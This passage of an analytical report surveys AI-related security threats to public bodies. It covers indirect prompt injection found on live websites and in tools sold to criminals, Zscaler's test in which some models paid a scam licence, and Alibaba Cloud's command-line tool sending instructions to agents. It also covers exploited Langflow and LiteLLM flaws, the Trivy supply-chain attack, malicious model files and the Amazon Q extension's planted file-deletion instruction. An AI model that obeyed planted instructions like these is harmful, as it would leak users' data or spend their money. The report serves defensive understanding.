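The study found about 170 attempts to steal data or run harmful commands. A 32% rise from that base would add about 54 cases across a very large part of the web. Google's categories differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Both studies searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and would have missed attacks that used new wording. They would also have missed sites that showed their instructions only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, as a careful attacker's site probably would.

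Reports from security companies, which sell protection against these attacks, tend to sound more alarming. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten examples that Forcepoint found on live sites and concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. Two were designed to get money, including one that gave an AI agent the steps to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another was designed to obtain an access key, and another to delete what looked like a backup folder.

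Other prompts hardly look like crimes. One was meant to make the assistant write a poem about corn, another was meant to make it fill its summary with the word "cows", and a third was labelled an AI joke. The prompt meant to obtain an access key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani attributes the similar wording on different sites to organised tooling, but copied jokes would produce the same pattern. The report identifies no victim. Google and Forcepoint published their findings in the same week of April 2026, and neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

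Unit 42 found a more determined attempt in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden prompts, each meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The seller used invisible text, coded text and instructions in several languages, so that one prompt might work if the others failed. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such prompts have worked on an advertising checker in actual use.

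### How often the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize web pages containing 100 of the prompts they had found, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models that received the pages as plain text followed them in 8% of trials. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like any other text on the page.

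The low overall rate is partly due to trials that ended in errors, which don't show that the model resisted the attack. When the researchers supplied the full response from the website, a quarter of the trials ended this way, often because the page was too long for the model. In six cases, the model recognised the attack and warned about the instruction, but then followed it.

Hidden instructions can do more harm when an agent can spend money than when it only writes summaries. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that offered documentation for a non-existent Python package. A programmer's agent looking for help with an error could find the site through a search engine. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence as the way to resolve the error and gave the steps for paying. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and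 make payments without a spending limit, using a closed environment and no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Four models out of 26 is about 15%, far above the 1.6% in the summary test, although the first figure is a share of models and the second a share of attempts. The scam's instructions also suited the task much better, because buying a licence is a plausible step in fixing a software error, while reciting random numbers is not part of summarising a page. CAISI's attack, which specialists designed specifically for ChatGPT Agent, worked about half the time. An attacker who knows an agent's task can probably expect much better results than the crude prompts on the web suggest.

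Zscaler also tested models on a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text describing it as the real site. One model accepted the fake as genuine when given the page alone, and another did when given the page among other sources. None did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

The payment scam would earn little at this price. If agents used the 26 models equally, the scammer would make an average of about 46 cents per visit from agents able to pay, and would need nearly 1,100 such visits to make $500. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the scammer may have kept the sums small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Ten linked projects advertised similar sites. One site had a web address styled like a transit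 authority's permit office, which suggests the scammer expected some agents to be paying official fees.

Zscaler's findings include no losses, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the results. An AI system generated the entry's summary, and the OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. Anyone who uses such a database to count incidents could easily count this attempt as a theft.

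### Tools for sale, and a supplier's own prompts

Criminals now sell tools for writing prompts and hiding them in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found these tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the trend to wider notice in August.

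The calendar tool is probably the most worrying for an office. Some systems add an invitation to the recipient's calendar before the recipient accepts it, and an assistant that summarizes the day will then read the instructions hidden in the agenda. In the example Proofpoint saw, the instructions were to upload financial data and then delete the prompt. The PDF tool looks less reliable because it placed the instructions in a part of the file that an assistant might never process.

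At $150 a month, F would be a tiny fraction of the £50,000 in the earlier example. But the subscription covers only the text and its disguise, so the customer still needs p to be high enough to make money. Proofpoint gives no evidence that attacks using these tools have succeeded.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight studied 16 criminal forums and found that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67% between February and August 2026. The figure does not separate prompt injection from the other two topics, and all AI discussion on the same forums grew by 45%.

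The most recent case involved a large supplier, Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026 a developer in China found that the company's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their cloud services, was returning instructions addressed to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that after about an hour of normal use, some requests produced a long block of English text instead of an answer. The text instructed the agent to send back the user's login name, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions.

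Alibaba Cloud said it had meant to identify suspicious automated traffic and would stop sending such prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because it blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could produce the response with a single request. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

In this case, letting agents read only trusted sources would not have kept the text out, because it came from the provider's own service over a connection with a valid certificate. A public body could hardly tell its agents to ignore replies from the company that runs its servers. Alibaba Cloud presented this as a security measure, but an intruder who gained control of such a service could send agents any instructions the same way.

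### Public bodies

A news search in early December 2026 found no confirmed breach of a public body through instructions hidden in an email, document or web page. One search cannot rule out such a breach, but there are good reasons why confirmed cases might be rare.

The first is that criminals have little need of the technique yet. Proofpoint's researchers suspect that attackers have not changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Google's researchers expect attackers to weigh the effort against the gain, and note that until recently a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Many public bodies still use assistants that only search and draft, so someone who wants to steal money from a council will probably do better by sending a false invoice.

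Poor records could also hide an attack. With EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and ShadowLeak would have left no trace on the victim's network. David C advises organisations to consider recording the model's full inputs and outputs and every use of a tool, and to watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually need several tries to get the wording right. The Irish survey suggests that few public bodies are ready for this. Some may also hesitate because keeping full records of a council's assistant would mean storing a second copy of many residents' private details. The supplier of a hosted product may hold the most useful evidence, so Microsoft was better placed than any customer to say whether anyone had used EchoLeak.

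Reporting rules provide only limited information about these attacks. Under data protection law in the UK and the European Union, an organisation must tell the regulator about most personal data breaches that put people at risk, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, so breaches it doesn't notice go unreported. The notice is not normally public, and it may describe the cause only as unauthorised access to a mailbox. If a hidden line in a CV gets the wrong candidate an interview, there may be no data breach to report.

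For ordinary crime, lack of interest is probably the main explanation. Theft and extortion are usually noticed eventually, because money disappears or a demand arrives, so a large wave of successful attacks would be hard to miss even with bad records. Even the planted instruction in the Amazon Q coding extension, which reached users through a tampered release, was discovered quickly. By contrast, a spy who used a planted email to read a ministry's files would want to stay undetected, and the ministry might never find out if it kept no record of what its assistant had read and sent.

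## Exploited flaws in the software that runs AI

There is far more evidence of attackers breaking into the software around AI models than of attackers planting instructions for the models themselves. Most of the flaws they exploit in this software are familiar, such as a missing login check or a program that runs code sent by a stranger. But the products are new. They often hold credentials for many other systems, and organisations have adopted them in a hurry.

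### What surrounds the model

Suppose a council wants a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections. A developer can build it by connecting boxes in a workflow builder such as Langflow. One box takes the resident's question, another looks up the address in a database, and a third sends the question and the search result to a language model. An AI gateway such as LiteLLM may pass the chatbot's requests to the model and track costs. If the council runs the model on its own machines, it needs a model server such as Ollama, which loads the model and returns its answers.

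To do this work, the builder needs a password for the database and a key for the AI provider's service. Anyone who has the key can use the account, and the owner gets the bill. Even if the chatbot only answers questions about bins, the server it runs on could hold a password that opens the records of every household in the area.

These servers are often open to the internet. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) links this to a Langflow feature that lets users share a page where outsiders can try a chatbot without installing anything. Langflow also logs visitors in automatically by default, according to a HackerNoon article by the discoverer of one of its flaws. This is convenient for a developer testing it on a laptop, but dangerous if the same set-up later moves to a public server. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the research team at the security company Sysdig,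 adds that data science teams often install such tools outside the normal security review and may be slower to update them.

VPN Central's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* reports that a search found about 7,000 copies of Langflow on the public internet. Not all were vulnerable, and Reiter and colleagues could identify only hundreds that were. Neither count shows how many belong to public bodies.

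### Langflow

Langflow lets users write parts of a workflow in the programming language Python, so it has to run code they supply. If it doesn't check who sent the code, anyone who can reach the server can run a program there. Because Langflow needs this ability, its developers can only restrict who may supply code and what that code can access. Log4j, by contrast, did not need to act on commands in the text it recorded.

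The first flaw that attackers used, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checked whether Python code was valid. Visitors could use the function to run any code without logging in. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the flaw was published on 7 April 2025, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 5 May. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

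The researcher Aviral Srivastava later studied that fix and found the same type of flaw in the Langflow function that runs public chatbots. This function has to work without a login because visitors have no account, but it also accepted a new version of the workflow from the visitor, including any Python it contained. The 2025 fix of requiring a login would not have worked here because it would have shut out the people the chatbot was for.

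The advisory describing this second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, came out on the evening of 17 March 2026. Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after publication. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory described the weak function precisely enough for attackers to write their own. The first attacks came from automated scanners that only tested whether the exploit worked. Within 30 hours of publication, someone was copying the files and settings where Langflow keeps passwords and keys. Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses in two days. There were probably fewer than six attackers, because some of the addresses used identical code or sent data to the same server.

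Security researchers also scan for new flaws, so SC Media asked Sysdig whether the activity it saw might have come from other researchers. Michael Clark, who leads Sysdig's threat research, replied that researchers don't normally download further malicious programs onto a machine, as some of these visitors tried to do. His argument is convincing for the later visitors but hardly applies to the scanners, which ran one harmless command.

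*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) reports that attackers had used an older flaw, CVE-2026-33017, thousands of times by late June. It also describes an intruder who tried both flaws on one server. CVE-2026-55255 had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, against 9.3 for the older flaw. It let a logged-in user run somebody else's workflow, but only with that workflow's long random identifier. The intruder obtained some identifiers, made two attempts with the instruction "leak api keys", and then returned to the older, easier flaw for several more rounds. Severity scores mainly reflect how much damage a flaw could do, but this intruder seems to have cared more about how easy a flaw was to use.

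CVE-2026-55255 still matters to a public body that shares a hosted copy of Langflow with others. A well-built shared service keeps the code each customer runs inside that customer's own compartment, but an attacker could use this flaw to reach one council's data from another council's account. The request looks almost normal, so it could go through without attracting much attention.

Reiter and colleagues watched two intruders on decoy servers for several weeks. One installed a program to collect passwords and keys, along with software for remote control. The other mined cryptocurrency, then switched off the machine's security log and used the machine to look for new targets. Switching off the log would have left a real victim with a gap in its records when it needed them. Both intruders seemed to want money, either from the keys or from the computing power.

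Five more flaws were reported as exploited in August 2026. Between 1 and 11 August, VulnCheck, where Reiter and colleagues work, added four Langflow flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, including one with a CVE number from 2024. CISA also listed one of these, CVE-2026-9198, which Field Effect (2026) describes as combining a login bypass with a way to run code. The developers had released a fix in July.

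The fifth flaw, CVE-2026-0768, was again in a function that checks code. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) dates the first attacks to 29 August, nearly eight months after an advisory was published in January. Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 had begun within 20 hours. By 1 September, VulnCheck's decoys in the UK had recorded more than 360 attempts from roughly 20 addresses. Langflow tightened its code checks that day but had not confirmed that this fixed the flaw. In mid-October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) was still reporting attempts against a critical Langflow flaw.

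Installing an update keeps new intruders out, but any keys that earlier intruders copied still work. An organisation also has to replace every key and password the server held. It may not realise this is necessary, because the theft doesn't cause a crash or come with a ransom demand.

Restrictive settings can help protect software even before it is updated. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an intruder used the AI model DeepSeek to try to exploit CVE-2026-33017 but failed because of the target's configuration.

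The evidence for CVE-2026-33017 comes close to the fifth stage, exploited at scale. The method is scripted and takes little effort, and Clark refers to stolen cloud keys and hijacked machines beyond the decoys. He also writes that about 7,000 servers were under attack, but that figure closely matches the number of Langflow servers on the internet and is not a count of victims.

### LiteLLM

A gateway is in some ways a better target than a workflow builder because its purpose is to hold keys. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports more than 90 million monthly downloads of LiteLLM, and many other products contain it.

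CVE-2026-42271, a LiteLLM flaw disclosed in April 2026, was in a feature for testing a new tool connection before saving it. To run the test, LiteLLM started whatever program the user had named in the settings. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key but not that the user was an administrator. Anyone with even the most limited key could therefore run any command on the server that held everyone else's keys.

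LiteLLM handles web requests with Starlette, a free software framework that had its own flaw, CVE-2026-48710 or "BadHost", which lets an attacker bypass the login check. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker who combined BadHost with the LiteLLM flaw needed no key. A public body might reasonably have given the LiteLLM flaw low priority because only its own staff had keys. It would have had to know that LiteLLM contained Starlette to see the mistake.

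CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalogue on 8 June 2026 and gave agencies until 22 June to fix it. At that point, no details of the attacks were public, and nobody had confirmed that attackers were also using the Starlette flaw. In early September, CISA listed seven more vulnerabilities, including flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attackers were by then targeting both products, but the listings don't show that anyone had combined flaws in the two in a real attack.

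Check Point, another security company, found two more flaws in LiteLLM. One let users with minimal privileges reach the administrators' controls. The other let a user direct the gateway's requests to a server of their choice, which would give an attacker the AI provider's key contained in each request. Check Point told TechRadar that both flaws belong to a well-understood class of error. Separately, attackers had published tampered copies of LiteLLM in March.

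### AI products in the KEV catalogue

The dated KEV entries for AI products come to at least nine, one in 2025 and eight in 2026.

| Date listed | Product | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 |
| 21 May 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 |
| 7 July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 |
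| 21 July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-0770 |
| 4 August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 |
| Early September 2026 | LiteLLM | A second flaw |
| 23 November 2026 | MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 |

The September batch also included Kestra, which automates workflows. The table leaves out Kestra and Starlette because both have many uses besides AI. It may also be missing others, so nine is a minimum.

The catalogue undercounts attacks. The table has three entries for the first half of 2026, while Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products over the same months, including flaws in Ollama, the workflow tools n8n, Dify and Flowise, and MLflow, which developers use to track models. VulnCheck's decoys attracted attacks on 61 of the vulnerabilities newly exploited in that half-year, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. By mid-August, CISA had listed half of the 12 Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's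 list, so a public body that waited for CISA to list a flaw before acting would have ignored the other six.

A listing is also very weak evidence of victims in government, because CISA counts attacks on decoys and sends its orders to federal agencies whether or not anyone has attacked them. When CISA listed CVE-2026-9198, nobody had published details of how attackers were using it.

MONAI Label is an exception, because a real victim is known. Hospitals and researchers use this software to mark up medical images for training AI. It did not restrict where uploaded files were saved, so an outsider could put a program where the server would later run it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) summarises a report by Amazon's threat researchers, who found that suspected China-linked attackers had used AI agents to take full control of a university's server. The attacks began in September, two months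 before the flaw had a CVE number. This puts MONAI Label at the fourth stage, although we can infer little about hospitals or government departments from one university server.

### CISA's new deadlines

The deadlines attached to these listings shrank. Agencies had three weeks to deal with the first Langflow flaw in May 2025 and two weeks for CVE-2026-33017, with a deadline of 8 April 2026 according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). They had three days for CVE-2026-9198 in August.

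Between the second and third of those dates, CISA changed the rules with *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that civilian federal agencies must follow by law. It replaced two older directives, one of which set deadlines for everything in the KEV catalogue without considering how exposed a system was. The new deadlines depend on four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives total control of the system.

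Under the directive's table, a flaw that meets any three of the four criteria must be fixed within three days. A flaw with only KEV status and total control gets 14 days, although Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that those two alone are enough for the three-day deadline. CyberScoop's example is a flaw that meets all four criteria, which could leave readers thinking that all four are necessary. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations.

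| Criteria the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| All four, or KEV status and total control plus one other | 3 days, and a check for intruders |
| Any other three | 3 days |
| Any two, except automation with total control | 14 days |
| KEV status only | 14 days |
| Automation with total control | 60 days |
| Public exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

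DePinto and Wang point out in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that these are calendar days, so a fix for a flaw listed on a Friday is due on Monday.

CVE-2026-33017 is a useful test of the table, although the directive didn't yet exist in March. On a publicly exposed server, the flaw would have met the criteria for exposure, automation and total control from the start, so an agency would have had three days to fix it. Attackers arrived after 20 hours, which would have given them about two days to get in before the deadline. The agency would not have had to check for intruders, because that requirement applies only to flaws in the KEV catalogue, and CISA didn't list this one until eight days after the advisory. An agency that patched on the third day without checking could have left stolen keys in use.

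Agencies can sometimes get a longer deadline by taking a system off the internet. Before the KEV listing, this would have extended the deadline for CVE-2026-33017 from three days to 60. Afterwards it would have made no difference, because KEV status, automation and total control are together enough to set the three-day deadline.

### Whether agencies can comply

Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines apply in full from 7 December 2026. CISA argues that they are realistic largely by citing the large agency where only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class. Staff who no longer rush to fix minor flaws should have time for the serious ones. But at that rate, an agency with 200,000 unpatched vulnerabilities across its machines would still have to fix 2,000 of them within three days.

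Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expected frequent three-day deadlines. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up with them. Figures quoted by CISA give his doubt some support. Organisations of all kinds fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

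He seems to have been right about the frequency. In October, CISA gave agencies three days to deal with four flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay. One of the Palo Alto updates was not expected until two days before the deadline, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). In November, agencies had until the 26th, Thanksgiving Day, to deal with flaws in MONAI Label and an email security product (Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief*, 2026), and until the next day to deal with three more.

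Some fixes require more than installing an update. One of those three flaws was in a website component that its developers had abandoned years earlier, so Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) passes on advice to replace it. Sources conflict on whether MONAI Label has a fix. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed, while Intruder lists version 0.8.6 as the fix. An agency with no update to install may have to switch the software off.

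Checking for intruders is probably harder to do on time than patching. Inside Privacy sets out the recommended timetable, which starts when CISA lists the flaw. Within two hours, an agency should work out whether the rule applies and call in the right team. Within a day, it should save the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and only then install the patch. A written report is due by the end of the third day. Several agencies struggled to investigate the SolarWinds intrusions even though they had much longer than three days.

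Agencies may also have trouble finding their AI tools, a difficulty the table doesn't cover. CISA publishes its own answers on KEV status, automation and control for every CVE number, so agencies only have to work out which of their systems are exposed. To do that, they must know the systems exist, but an agency may have no record of a Langflow server that a data team set up for a pilot, or of a copy of LiteLLM inside another product.

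Most organisations that run public services have no such deadlines. The directive covers civilian federal agencies but not national security systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same December date, which should also help their other customers. CISA has "strongly encouraged" states, local governments and infrastructure operators to follow the directive, according to AFCEA, but it can't require them to. A rural water company that runs Langflow therefore has to decide for itself how quickly to act, although it faces the same scanners as a federal department.

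## Malicious packages, model files and coding tools

A developer building a chatbot for a council writes only a small part of its code. Much of the rest comes from free packages, the model may be a file from a public collection, and an AI coding tool may choose which packages to install. Attackers have tried to deliver malicious code through all three, with very different results.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

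Trivy is a free program that checks other software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version of their software. The pipeline holds passwords and keys for the services it publishes to, and a scanner running inside it can often read them.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, dates the first break-in to late February 2026. A configuration error in Trivy's pipeline gave the attackers a privileged access token, which works like a password for a program. According to Secorvo (2026), a German security consultancy, the pipeline ran code proposed by outsiders and gave it full rights over the project. A checking tool had reported the error on 29 November 2025. Secorvo adds that the attackers used an AI bot called hackerbot-claw, but the error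 was a well-known type.

Trivy's developers replaced their passwords and keys on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered an add-on that runs Trivy in pipelines on GitHub, where many developers keep their code. Users request the add-on by version tag, a label that the add-on's owner can move to a different copy of the code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious copies, so a pipeline that had requested the same version for years now ran malicious code.

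The malware collected keys for cloud services, servers and code repositories. It then let the genuine scan run, so developers saw the results they expected. The malicious release was available for 3 hours and 20 minutes and the altered add-on for about 12 hours. Three days later the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions.

One of the affected pipelines apparently belonged to LiteLLM, the AI gateway. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that this pipeline downloaded the newest version of Trivy each time it built LiteLLM. The malware could then steal the token for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers "believe" the theft began with Trivy. Help Net Security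 calls the link likely, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats it as established.

Both releases searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) warned that the malware could run whenever a Python program started in the same environment, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

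According to PyPI, which took the releases down, they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and NHS England almost three hours, but PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times over the same period, so nearly half of the installations fetched the latest version automatically. The number of victims must be much smaller than 119,000, because one pipeline can install a package many times a day. Users who had set their software to install an older version were safe, as were those running LiteLLM's official ready-made copy of the gateway.

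PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) recommends waiting about seven. Either delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. Waiting seems to conflict with CISA's three-day deadlines for urgent fixes. PyPI suggests exempting security updates, but the organisation then has to be sure that a release is a security update.

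A delay would not have protected pipelines that used the moved tags, because the version they specified was already old. The FBI advises developers to identify such add-ons by cryptographic fingerprint rather than by tag, since any change to the code produces a different fingerprint.

### Public bodies among the victims

The European Commission is a confirmed victim, through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal updates. On 19 March, the day that version was released, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They created a second key to avoid detection and began reconnaissance. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later.

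By then the attackers had copied about 340 gigabytes of data, including names, email addresses and some messages from the public. The account supported the Commission's web hosting service, so the data related to as many as 71 of the service's clients: 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, posted the data online on 28 March. The websites kept running. The stolen key also gave control over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them.

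There is less evidence from other countries. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a public alert after organisations reported several compromises related to Trivy. Help Net Security quotes the BSI as saying it believed at the time that no data had been taken. The quoted alert doesn't indicate whether any of the organisations were public bodies. NHS England issued a warning but reported no victim in the health service. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*, NCSC Ireland asked organisations to share any signs of compromise so it could track the extent of the attack. CISA added the Trivy compromise to the KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies until 9 April to deal with it, but this doesn't show that the attackers had reached any of them.

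Infrastructure operators can be exposed even if they write no software. WaterISAC, an American organisation that shares security information among water utilities, warns its members in the notice *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* about compromised tools at their suppliers.

The Australian Federal Police estimate that the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The police say the code spread into systems in government, universities and private companies. The tampering with Trivy and LiteLLM is therefore at the fifth stage, exploited at scale.

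Some larger figures need more care. Willing's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) reports research by the security company CloudSEK that linked the LiteLLM attack to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, a post on a personal blog, describes the 434,000 as captured files and notes that a single pipeline could produce many of them. It adds that finding an organisation's data in the archive does not prove that anyone broke into its systems. The Drop Times' *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Findings Highlight External Dependencies in Drupal AI Workflows* (2026) notes that the August research distinguished the wider Trivy compromise from the later attack on LiteLLM, so LiteLLM probably does not account for the whole total.

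In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with offences connected to the campaign. The charges remain unproven. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police described a "highly organised syndicate". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, thought the group was "not especially sophisticated" and succeeded by quickly using other people's published exploits and ideas. This reuse kept F low in the profit formula, while every stolen publishing token opened up a new set of targets.

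### Model files that run code

A model's parameters are numbers, but some file formats that store them can also carry a program. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. An instruction can call a Python function by name, which helps to rebuild complicated data but also lets an attacker call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file loads, before anyone uses the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

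Python's documentation has long warned against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. But PyTorch, the framework in the torchtriton case, saved models in this format, and developers got used to downloading them from strangers.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, developed a safer format called safetensors. Each file starts with a list of the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads the file only has to copy numbers into memory, so the file contains no instructions for an attacker to misuse. The security company Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no way to make a file run code. The numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor, though, and some models come with separate Python code that the user must also trust.

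In January 2025, PyTorch's developers made it safer by allowing only a limited set of functions by default when a file is loaded. A few months later, they disclosed that attackers could get round this restriction in older versions. Many model publishers have been slow to switch from the pickle format. In 2025, Andreas Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used it.

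Estimates of how many public models are malicious vary widely. Jian Zhao and colleagues examined 705,000 models in 2024 and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. The security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, nearly 4% if each came from a different repository. Protect AI's figure is higher mainly because it includes files that use risky functions for innocent reasons. For a public body deciding whether to download a model, Zhao's figure is closer to the chance of an actual attack, but it includes only the malicious models the researchers could detect.

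Scanners do miss some malicious files. Picklescan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, checks files against a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can look for one that its developers left out. In early 2025 the company Sonatype found that a file could call Python's own package installer, which was not on the list, to fetch malicious code.

Around the same time, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged. Their maker had compressed them in an unusual way and damaged each file just after the malicious instructions. The scanner failed on the damaged files, but Python carries out instructions in order, so it would run the attack before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial than a real attack.

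In a seemingly more serious case in May 2025, three packages on PyPI posed as tools from Alibaba's AI laboratory and hid malware inside a PyTorch model file, where few security products scanned for it. The malware collected details about users and their machines. The packages had about 1,600 downloads in less than a day, but no victim came forward. Unsafe model files are therefore firmly at the third stage and probably close to the fourth.

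### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q is an AI assistant that developers can add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system to insert code into the extension. Amazon published the altered extension in an official release on 17 July. The extension had nearly a million installations.

The inserted code was meant to start Amazon's coding agent with its permission checks off and tell it in plain English to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a coding mistake had prevented the code from running and no customer environment was affected. It replaced the release after researchers warned about it on 23 July.

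The weakness in Amazon's build system reached the fourth stage because an intruder used it against a real company, but the destructive instruction did not, since it never ran. The instruction also gave the intruder little extra power, because code that can start an agent on someone's computer can usually delete the files itself. Its main advantage may be that security software that scans for known malicious code could miss an English sentence.

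A month later, a similar method worked. Attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, with malware that looked for AI coding assistants on the developer's machine. If the malware found one, it prompted the assistant to list files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The attack exposed more than 2,000 credentials, some of which the malware collected without using an assistant. This use of coding assistants therefore belongs at the fourth stage. As with Amazon Q, the attackers' code was already running before any model was involved.

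### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them on a public package index. A developer who then installs the recommended package gets the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In 2024 Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the output, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. At the commercial rate, a developer who accepted five package recommendations would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.948^5) of getting at least one invented name, if errors were independent. Coding models have improved a great deal since, so current rates are probably lower.

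To exploit these errors, an attacker also has to register a name that a model will suggest again, and the models invented 205,474 different names. But when the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten further attempts. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions, note which invented names recur and register those, usually for free.

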